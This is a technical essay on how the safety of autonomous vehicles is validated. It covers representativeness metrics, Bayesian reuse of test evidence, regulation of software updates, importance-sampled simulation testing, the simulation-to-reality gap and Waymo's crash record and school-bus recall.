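*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), by Filos, Tigas and colleagues, tests the driving itself by putting learned planners into simulated scenes that were missing from the training data, such as roundabouts and hills. Their method trains several copies of a model on the same human drives. The copies tend to agree where the data determine the right response and differ where the data underspecify it, so disagreement can serve as a warning. The car can then choose the plan with the best worst-case score across the copies, or ask a human expert if the copies disagree too much. This helped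 in some of the unfamiliar scenes but not all. It can't help when every copy has learned the same mistake, such as predicting German car sizes in other countries.

In the junction study, newer driving models also did worse when tested outside their developers' own simulators. Part of that drop comes from differences in how the simulators produce images, so it is probably larger than the drop a move between real cities would cause.

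### Measuring how representative the tests were

To use the transfer bound, an assessor has to know both the mix in the tests and the mix in use. The assessor can find the test mix by counting, but has to estimate the mix in use from weather records, traffic surveys or a sample of real driving, and that estimate remains uncertain.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure the mismatch that takes this uncertainty into account. They sort scenarios into categories such as "adverse weather, town, night, heavy traffic, low speed" and compute

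D = ½ Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

where aₖ is the share of tests in category k and bₖ its share of real driving. D is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the dry and rainy cities, with heavy rain as the only distinction, it is 0.19.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate each bₖ by combining observations with an initial guess, which may come from experts or published statistics. Suppose an assessor guesses that 5% of driving is wet, and 12 of 100 observed scenarios turn out to be wet. If the guess counts for 5 observations, the estimate is 11.7%; if it counts for 20, the estimate is 10.8%. Nobody can say exactly how much weight a guess deserves, so they try a range of weights and report D as an interval.

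That interval can be misleadingly narrow because it reflects uncertainty about how much weight to give the guess, but not sampling error. If 12 of 100 sampled scenarios are wet, the true share of wet scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

The worked example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues is artificial. It has 32 categories, from five conditions with two values each, and a suite of 1,600 generated scenarios that deliberately contains too many difficult ones. D still comes out between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they interpret as showing that the suite is highly representative. These values are consistent with a calculation that also uses the suite's own 1,600 scenarios as the observations of real driving, in which case the suite would closely resemble "real driving" whatever it contained. Working backwards from the published values gives a difference of about 0.37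 between the suite and the initial guess. The researchers list the problem of test suites and real-world estimates that share data as future work.

Even an accurate D says little about rare failures. It limits the damage from a change of mix, since

p_use ≤ p_test + D

but a D of 0.0045 would still let the failure probability rise by 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the 0.1% that 3,000 clean tests established. If a dangerous situation goes from 1 in 100,000 scenarios to 1 in 1,000, D may change by only 0.001, while the worst-case failure rate grows a hundredfold. For rain the comparison goes the other way: D allows 19.1%, the transfer bound only 2%. An assessor concerned with rare failures needs the ratio for each category, and not just an overall distance.

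The categories have to be combinations, because separate statistics for rain and darkness don't show how much driving happens in both. If 20% of driving is in rain, 30% is in the dark and the two are unrelated, then 6% is in both. In a city with wet winters it could be 12%. The method therefore models such dependencies, but 20 two-valued conditions would produce over a million categories, most of them with no observations.

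### Carrying old tests over with conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reason to think the new setting is no harder than the old one, even if the two can't be compared category by category. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which gives the lowest confidence consistent with what the assessor believes, can include this belief. Zhao and colleagues used it this way for a car that moves from city A to city B. As before, the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate in A meets the engineering goal ε. The new input is φ, the assessor's confidence that the rate in B is no higher than in A.

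After n_A clean miles in A and n_B in B, the confidence that the rate in B is no higher than p is at least

G / [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n_B]

where G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B). The formula weighs three explanations of the clean record. G stands for a car that meets the goal in both cities. The term with 1 − θ stands for a car that is slightly too dangerous in both, and clean miles in either city count against it. In the term with 1 − φ, the car is practically perfect in A and too dangerous in B, so only miles in B count against it.

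With θ = 0.9 and a goal a hundred times below the human death rate, 69 million clean miles gave 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers in A. To claim the same for B, it has to drive further:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles still needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a 1% doubt, B requires 19 million miles, and with a 20% doubt it requires more than twice as many miles as A did, even though the car has a clean record from A. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessment of A started from a strong belief about A, whereas the assessment of B starts only from the weaker belief that B compares well with A. If the assessor could justify the 90% belief for B directly, 69 million miles in B would be enough and the record from A would be unnecessary.

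The 69 million miles in A reduce the number needed in B by only about 20 million. Under the same formula, an assessor with an 80% belief and no miles in A would need about 195 million in B. More driving in A lowers the requirement in B further, but never below about 160 million. Beyond that point, additional miles in A raise it again, because an extremely long clean record there makes it more plausible that A was simply the easy city.

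*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies the idea to a change of season and counts failures per scenario instead of deaths per mile. A car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios in spring and summer. The inputs are:

- 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.
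- 90% confidence that the summer half of the year is no worse than the winter half. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer.
- The number of scenarios without a failure in each season.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and none from winter, the published confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so on average an old winter test counts for about an eighth of a new summer test. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, for the same reason that it does between cities.

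The exact numbers deserve some caution because one prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives a confidence below the supposed minimum. This prior puts 80% of its weight on a summer failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, it gives a confidence of only 82.7%. The paper also omits the proof of its theorem. Its general point, that old evidence deserves partial credit, does not depend on these figures.

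The argument depends more on the 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Having fewer adverse scenarios makes summer safer if the system's failures are spread over bad weather in general, but a system that has trouble recognising motorcyclists could fail more often in summer, when more of them are on the road. The argument also works only from winter to summer, because an assessor who tested in summer could hardly be 90% confident that winter is no worse. A developer who wants to reuse results should therefore test in the hardest season first.

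### A retrained model is a different system

A software update changes f(x) itself, potentially for every x, so the transfer bound no longer applies. Developers usually respond with *regression tests*, which check that the new version still passes cases the old version passed.

In terms of probability,

p_new = p_old − r + b

where r is the chance that a scenario makes the old version fail but not the new one, and b is the chance of the reverse. The engineers who made the update know which fault they were trying to remove, so they can test for r, though a repair may still fall short, as Waymo's first software fix for stopped school buses did. The difficulty is b. If the new version passes m randomly drawn scenarios that the old one also passed, b is below about 3/m, so keeping b below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 scenarios. That is as many as it would take to show from scratch that the new version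 itself fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Engineers need fewer tests when a new version leaves most of the car's behaviour exactly the same. They can feed recorded sensor data to both versions and compare the steering and braking commands. Suppose the commands differ in only 1 scenario in 1,000. In the rest, the result must be the same as before, so testers can focus on the scenarios where the commands differ. If the new version passes all 300 scenarios drawn at random from these, it fails in less than 1% of all the scenarios where the commands differ, and b is below 1 in 100,000. Showing this without the comparison would take 300,000 tests.

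This works well for a change to one hand-written rule, such as a rule for trams. But after retraining, nearly every command may differ slightly. The engineers would have to decide which differences are too small to matter, and the junction study suggests that this is hard.

CBI is another option, since Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for a new version as for a new city. Here φ is the confidence that the update made nothing worse overall. At 80%, the new version needs about 170 million clean miles. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover this in about nine weeks, so if the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version is replaced before it has driven enough miles. A higher φ needs separate justification, such as a long history of similar updates that all turned out well. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* keeps the software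 fixed and leaves updates to future work.

### Approving updates

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for all kinds of vehicles. A manufacturer must manage updates through an audited system and determine before each release whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. An identification number shows which approved software a car contains.

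So the manufacturer first judges whether an update matters. This is often easy with separate, hand-written modules, because a new music player does not affect the brakes. A retrained driving model affects the approved function by definition, so the manufacturer has to judge whether the effect is large enough to require new tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN draft resolution on AI in vehicles, which the World Forum for vehicle rules discussed in November 2023, recommends that AI updates should not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification. But an update can make a rare failure ten times as common while barely changing the car's average behaviour.

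In June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first general rules for automated driving, as UN Regulation No. 185 for countries with type approval and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 for others. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

The rules assume that the software does not learn inside the car in ways that change how it drives, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq, though the firm's heading calls this a prohibition. Either way, the new rules go further than Regulation 157, with good reason. If each car learned from its own trips, the cars in a fleet of 100,000 would soon drive differently from one another, and a test of one would no longer apply to the rest. Manufacturers may still collect data from the fleet, retrain the model centrally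 and send the result to every car if they have processes for managing updates.

The rules do not specify how much retesting such an update needs. GlobalAutoRegs lists the topics for a second phase of UN work, including thresholds for updates, software that adapts its parameters, and end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. A new working group will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. Japan has asked it to consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce and the causes of accidents are hard to trace.

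In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that an authority regulate AI mainly by auditing the manufacturer's organisation. The audit would cover how the company manages its data, develops and validates its models, controls changes and monitors the cars in use. Manufacturers would then need neither AI-specific product tests nor a new approval for every model update. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, wants similar relief when the surroundings change, so that manufacturers can adjust the ODD in small steps without full recertification.

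Requiring full approval for each update would delay repairs as well as new faults, and cars would keep the old version, with its known defect, while the authority tests the new one. But an audit of a company's process only shows that the company usually takes care, and because of underspecification even a careful process can produce models with different faults. A French proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would at least keep track of which version has which approval. Manufacturers could obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered, without repeating tests that apply to both.

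## Can simulation and deliberately hard tests make up for missing miles?

Each simulated test costs little, so a developer can put every new software version through situations that would take too long or be too dangerous to stage on a road. Testers can also fill the simulated traffic with reckless drivers, which makes each mile far more dangerous than a real one. Both methods are useful for finding failures. But to replace road miles, the tests also have to show how often the system would fail in real use, which a list of failures cannot do.

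### Finding failures without learning their rate

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to cause a simulated self-driving car to crash. The network controlled the eight nearest cars, each of which could brake, accelerate or change lanes every tenth of a second, and it earned 20 points for every crash. Most moments of driving taught it nothing because no crash was near, so the researchers discarded 99.3% of the time steps and trained the network on the rest. It became good at causing crashes, whereas a network trained on all the data did not. In one crash, three cars boxed in the tested car.

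Engineers can study such a crash and perhaps repair its cause, but they can't tell from it how often three drivers would do this on a real motorway, or whether any driver could have avoided the crash. Counting the crashes doesn't help, because the number rises with the network's capability and the hours of computing. A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret, because the car may be safe or the search may have missed the dangerous situations.

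To estimate a crash rate from deliberately hard tests, testers have to know how much more often they produced each situation than ordinary traffic would. In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, the tested car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 simulated drives through hostile traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million through ordinary traffic. Treating the first figure as the real crash rate would overstate the danger by a factor of about 20,000.

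### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution q that contains many dangerous ones, instead of from the operational distribution π, and count each failure in proportion to how often its scenario occurs naturally:

p ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × π(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests and xᵢ is the scenario in test i. The result f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it passed, and π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight of that test.

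Suppose one kind of violent cut-in always makes the system crash. It occurs in 1 in a million real scenarios, and the testers produce it in 1 in 100 tests. That makes it 10,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 tests there are about 100 crashes. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 tests gives the correct rate of 1 in a million. With ordinary traffic, the testers would need about 100 million tests to see 100 such crashes and reach the same precision, roughly 10% either way.

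The weight of a longer drive is a product of ratios, one for each manoeuvre by another driver. If a simulated driver swerves at one moment 1,000 times as often as a real one would, and later brakes hard ten times as often, a drive that contains both has a weight of 1/10,000. Changing every driver's behaviour at every moment would make the weights vary so much that a handful of drives would determine the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore let most cars drive naturally and made only selected cars behave dangerously at selected moments.

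For a simple driving model on a two-lane motorway, this method reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30% from 190 million to 91,000. The researchers also simulated 234 million drives through ordinary traffic, and the two crash rates agreed. They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision with 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while testing in ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million on each.

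The result also depends on π. If the testers believe the violent cut-in occurs once in a million scenarios but it really occurs once in 100,000, their estimate is ten times too low, however many tests they run. Recordings of everyday driving contain very few such events, so the frequencies that most affect the estimate are also the hardest to measure.

### Failures that the sampler rarely produces

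The estimate is correct on average only if the sampler has some chance of producing every scenario in which the system can fail. Feng and colleagues state this condition, but meeting it is not enough in practice.

Suppose the system in the example has a second fault, unknown to the testers, that makes it crash in another 10 of every million real scenarios. Their sampler produces those scenarios only once in a million tests, so there is a 99% chance that the fault never appears in 10,000 tests. The testers then report a crash rate of about 1 in a million, give or take 10%, when the true rate is 11 in a million, and they could not detect the error from their results. If the fault does appear, that one crash has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, some 90 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible test campaigns is exactly right,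 but nearly every campaign would report a rate far too low.

A sampler can only concentrate on dangerous situations if it contains some model of how the tested system drives. Developers usually build the sampler around a simpler stand-in, called a surrogate model. If the surrogate drives too differently from the tested system, the estimated crash rate can be wrong. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated overtaking and tested one standard model of driver behaviour with a sampler built around a more cautious model. The estimate did not converge to the true crash rate, probably because the sampler left out some situations that were harmless for the cautious driver but dangerous for the tested one.

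Yang and colleagues then combined three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious styles. The combination gave the right crash rate for all three vehicles they tested, including one with a learned driver. For the vehicle that had caused the earlier problem, this took 4.5 million tests, compared with 123 million in ordinary traffic.

This problem was easier than testing a commercial system. One of the stand-ins was identical to the vehicle that had caused the trouble, and the researchers knew the right answers because they could run their simple vehicles through ordinary traffic over a hundred million times. Nobody has such answers for a full driving system that crashes about as rarely as people do. Using several different stand-ins is safer than using one, but a learned system may fail in situations that all of them handle easily.

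Training can also make a sampler too narrow. When Feng and colleagues let their network learn only from drives that followed its current strategy, it caused more and more crashes. This made it better at finding failures, but the crash rate they calculated from its tests was too low.

The results of a shorter test depend more on the sampler. If the sampler produces a particular kind of crash once in 1,000 tests, there is an 89% chance that 117 tests will include none. Some conditions may be missing altogether. Feng and colleagues varied the behaviour of other vehicles on roads of several shapes, but not the light or the weather, which they suggest adding later.

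### A crash rate for Autoware

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a crash-rate test based on this method to accompany their competency test. They tried it on Autoware in the same simulation of Mcity, a University of Michigan test site with six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

The simulated drivers imitate recorded ones, but the recordings contain too few crashes to imitate, so the researchers gave each driver a small chance, at every moment, of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. They repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

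This match is weaker evidence of realistic traffic than Liu and colleagues take it to be, because the calibration had already pushed the simulated crash frequencies towards the real ones. A simulation can also have the right total while individual situations are too common or too rare, and the weights in importance sampling depend on the individual situations. The records describe crashes between human drivers, who may drive differently around a driverless car. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

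Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took about 936 hours on several cloud servers. After weighting, its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The sampler used a model of a human driver in place of Autoware, so it concentrated on situations that are dangerous for human drivers. The estimate may therefore miss failures peculiar to Autoware, but the estimated rate is already too high for anyone to approve the system.

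For a system this unsafe, importance sampling is barely necessary. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. A system as safe as human drivers would need 10 million miles for the same precision. Importance sampling would save far more work there, but missing a kind of failure could also change the verdict, and the trial with Autoware does not show how well the method would work on such a safe system.

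The laps were very useful for finding failures. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after another car strayed slightly towards it on the way in. It tried to plan a new path around the car, hit an error and did not move again. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other, so a tester with a list of prepared scenarios would probably have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. The crash rate alone would not have revealed the problem, because a stuck car doesn't count as a crash.

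In other laps, Autoware relied on its right of way and did not react to aggressive drivers until they were in its path, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a car that had a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. The developers had already listed this limitation in the manual. All these findings would be just as useful to the developers if the figure of 3.01 were wrong.

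Liu and colleagues could not check that figure in their physical trials. They drove a Lincoln with Autoware through virtual traffic for several laps of the real track and saw crashes like those in the simulation, but did not estimate a crash rate. They also bypassed Autoware's perception, as they had in the simulation. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software used its own sensors but took only part of the competency test. It passed ten cases, five with a turning car and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Liu and colleagues presented the trials as a demonstration that such testing is feasible, not as an assessment of either car.

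### What more simulated runs cannot correct

An importance-sampling estimate, however precise, describes the simulated road. In their work on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated failure rate and one measured on the road into three parts:

gap = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error on the road

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of tests and shrinks as the number grows. Simulator bias is the gap between simulated and real rates that would remain even after unlimited tests of both kinds. It might come from simulated tyres that grip too well, camera images that are too clean or pedestrians who are too predictable. Running the same simulator for longer reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

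Their worked example counts near-misses. On the road, a system has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios, or 3.4%. In simulation it has 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25%. The testers want to be 95% confident that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is

√(rate × (1 − rate) / number of tests)

The standard error is 0.81 percentage points for the road result and 0.33 for the simulation result, which combine to 0.88 for the gap between them. The observed gap is 1.15 points, so the confidence that the true gap is below 2 points is only 83%, and the simulator fails the check.

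The testers then double the simulated runs to 4,000 and count 102 near-misses, which raises the confidence to 91%. Most of this gain is luck, because near-misses happened to be more common in the new runs. If their rate had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would have reached only 84%. Even unlimited simulated runs at that rate would not have raised it above 85%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from having only 500 road scenarios.

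Engineers then improve the simulator. A new set of 2,000 runs has 58 near-misses, or 2.9%, and the confidence just passes 95%. The testers now run 50,000 scenarios and count 1,415 near-misses, a rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval applies only to the simulator, which they have checked only to within 2 percentage points, so the rate on the road could still be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. Engineers who keep changing a simulator until it agrees with the same 500 scenarios may also be fitting it to those scenarios, much as developers fit a driving system to a known test.

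The method does not work when failures are rare. Suppose the system fails in 1 of 10,000 road scenarios. The testers then have a 95% chance of seeing no failure in 500. If neither the road tests nor the simulation shows a failure, the observed gap is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the simulator passes at any tolerance. Even a simulator in which the car could never fail would pass. To see 17 failures on the road, as in the example with near-misses, the testers would need about 170,000 scenarios, and with that much road data they would hardly need the simulator to estimate the rate.

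Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that trusting a simulator on rare failures also requires evidence about its physical models and how carefully engineers developed it. They leave combining that evidence with test results to future work. Checking a simulator against near-misses is a reasonable start because they are common enough to count, but it could reproduce them well and still get crashes wrong.

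A simulator can match the real failure rate without being faithful, because its failures may be different ones. If it missed all 17 real near-misses and produced 17 others that could never happen, the rates would still match. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of error false confidence, which can put a dangerous car on the road, and the second kind false alarms, which waste engineers' time.

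Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Earlier experiments had found that failures in simulation only partly reproduce on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Most of the 235 studies try to make simulation more realistic, especially its scenarios, road users and sensor data. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as the accuracy of the sensor data and the behaviour of the car, and even those may not show which differences change the result of a test. For example, an error in simulated tyre grip may decide whether the car stops in time, while more realistic images may not affect whether it brakes.

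### Pairing road tests with simulated ones

Some simulator bias does no harm if testers can measure it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use pairs of results, in which the same scenario has one result from the road and one from the simulator. The developer also simulates many other recorded scenarios for which there is no road result. The estimate is then

road average + β × (simulated average over all other scenarios − simulated average over the pairs)

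where β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the system has near-misses in 3.4% of 500 road scenarios. In simulation it has them in 2.0% of the same 500 and in 2.25% of the others. The 500 were apparently a little easier than usual, so with β equal to 1 the estimate rises to 3.65%. The simulator has too few near-misses throughout, but this bias appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

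The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. With an unlimited supply of simulated scenarios, the number of road tests needed for a given precision falls to a fraction of

1 − ρ²

If simulated and road results have a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the road tests are still needed, compared with 75% at a correlation of 0.5. Luo and colleagues found consistent gains in experiments with driving data and a four-legged robot. They could often increase the correlation by training a model to predict road results from simulated ones, but they could not then use the training pairs in the estimate.

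The reduction in miles would not be enough for deaths. RAND calculated that it takes 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate to within 20% if that rate equals the human one, and even a correlation of 0.9 would reduce that only to about 1.7 billion. The developer would also have to know the correlation, which can't be estimated from road tests that contain no failures. Luo and colleagues expressly leave rare, extreme events to other methods.

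Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examined many proposals for reducing road tests. All had gaps in the argument or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. They also cite a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about the same amount of road testing for systems that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over as for current systems that the driver must supervise all the time. A manufacturer could drive that distance, but they point out that the usual statistical derivation would give one too long to be feasible for the more automated system.

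### Simulators that generate what no car has recorded

In older simulators, engineers build the streets and vehicles by hand or reconstruct them from recordings. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that generates the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions. This makes rare scenes much easier to produce. Waymo (2026) describes one that it built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. A simulation can follow a real event at first and then continue with generated camera and lidar data. Waymo gives a tornado and an encounter with an elephant as examples.

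The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes Waymo as saying that Genie's training on many varied videos lets the company explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet". Waymo had by then logged nearly 200 million miles on the road without a human driver, and billions in simulation. A developer can't add the simulated miles to the road miles in the 3/n bound, because a simulated record without failures bounds only the failure rate in the simulator.

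Generated scenes are well suited to finding failures. If the car hits a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate why. But to weight that result, testers would need to know how often elephants appear on real roads, which the simulator does not tell them. Simulation adds most in scenes that no car has recorded, but these are also the hardest to check because there are no road results to compare them with. An elephant that looks convincing to a person may still differ from a real one in the details that a learned driving system relies on.

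In ordinary scenes, a driving model can respond to simulated images much as it does to real ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave a driving model real camera frames and a learned simulator's versions of the same frames. The positions it planned to reach four seconds later differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop matched on 99.0% of the frames. This is encouraging for comparing how models handle everyday traffic, but a disagreement on 1 frame in 100 is large when studying rare failures. If a system fails in only 1 of 10,000 scenarios, all of its failures could involve frames on which the simulated image changes the decision. The comparison also started from real frames, so it can't show how a model responds to scenes that exist only in the simulator.

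Developers also use these simulators for training. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the driving model acts, the world model generates what its cameras would see next, and the same loop is used for both evaluation and training. The company's road testers reported that the trained models drove better, but the paper gives no quantitative road results, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement in simulation carries over to the road. A model trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which would raise its score on tests in that simulator without making it drive better on the road.

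The score that best predicts a model's driving in one setting may not be the best guide in another. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) looks for scores that developers can compute from recorded data, without letting the model drive, and that still predict how well it will drive. It compares such scores with results in simulation, on short real routes with a traffic light or a pedestrian, and on longer drives in everyday conditions. The paper introduces a measure that weights errors according to the model's uncertainty, but in everyday driving, the plain size of the errors in the model's actions predicted its performance better.

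Simulated results are difficult to check against real driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) presents detailed simulated copies of real junctions. Its researchers expect work that uses these copies to stay well aligned with real driving, but they had not yet tested this on the road under controlled conditions. They explain that no two drives through a real junction involve the same people making the same movements, and that directing the traffic to repeat itself could endanger others. Fitting a research model into a car with different sensors and controls also takes considerable work.

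*Beyond the Benchmark* shows that researchers can put such models into real vehicles. They also don't need the traffic to repeat itself if they follow Luo and colleagues, who let the car drive first and then replay each drive in the simulator. But most of these pairs of real and simulated drives will be uneventful, and a simulator that reproduces those well may still simulate a crash incorrectly.

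## What have driverless fleets shown that testing before release had not?

The longest records of driving without a human at the wheel come from the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. California also requires permits for testing and public service, but these are not type approval. American failures therefore show what a developer's own testing missed, not what an official test missed. Waymo had tested far more than a technical service would, using a scenario catalogue, ten years of road tests and large-scale simulation.

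### Fewer crashes than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
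|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Anyone suffered an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

We calculated the crash counts from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals from those counts, treating the human rate as exact. For all three kinds of crash, the difference between Waymo and human drivers is far too large to be chance. This is no longer true when the miles are split by city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

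Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in death rates. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over the same distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would only just have shown that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's evidence on deaths includes simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

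The fleet has also shown which kinds of crash remain, which a developer could hardly have measured before release. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while Waymo had 15. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. Because the mix is so different, nobody can work out Waymo's death rate by applying the human ratio of deaths to injuries.

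### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo acknowledges that no comparison with human drivers is perfect. It has to report any contact that causes damage or injury, while people often don't report their crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its advantage there probably looks slightly smaller than it is.

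The choice of human drivers matters more. The benchmark covers everyone on those streets, in old cars as well as new, while UN Regulation 157 takes a careful driver as its standard. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo helps a little. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. Newer cars alone therefore explain little of the gap, but the comparison with recent models can still include drunk drivers.

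Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, but it cannot do the same for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. Its cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty trips can't explain most of the difference in injuries, because airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did.

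Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the reduction in injury crashes, and none of the known objections implies an error close to that size. On these streets, the average Waymo mile is much safer than the average mile driven by a person, though it is less certain how it compares with a mile driven by a careful person.

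### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It said the car had passed close to the side where students were getting off, and that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. The school district in Austin documented 19 such incidents, including one while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

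Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long contained a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

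School buses were foreseeable, and Waymo had programmed the car to deal with them. The filing does not reveal whether anyone tested the August release on a stopped bus. The car might have passed such a test anyway, since the fault appeared only in certain circumstances. The fault also arose from the interaction between two functions, prediction and planning. The new prediction method may have been better on average, and giving way to a bus is usually right. Both functions could therefore have passed if engineers had tested them separately, as Amersbach and Winner proposed to reduce the number of tests.

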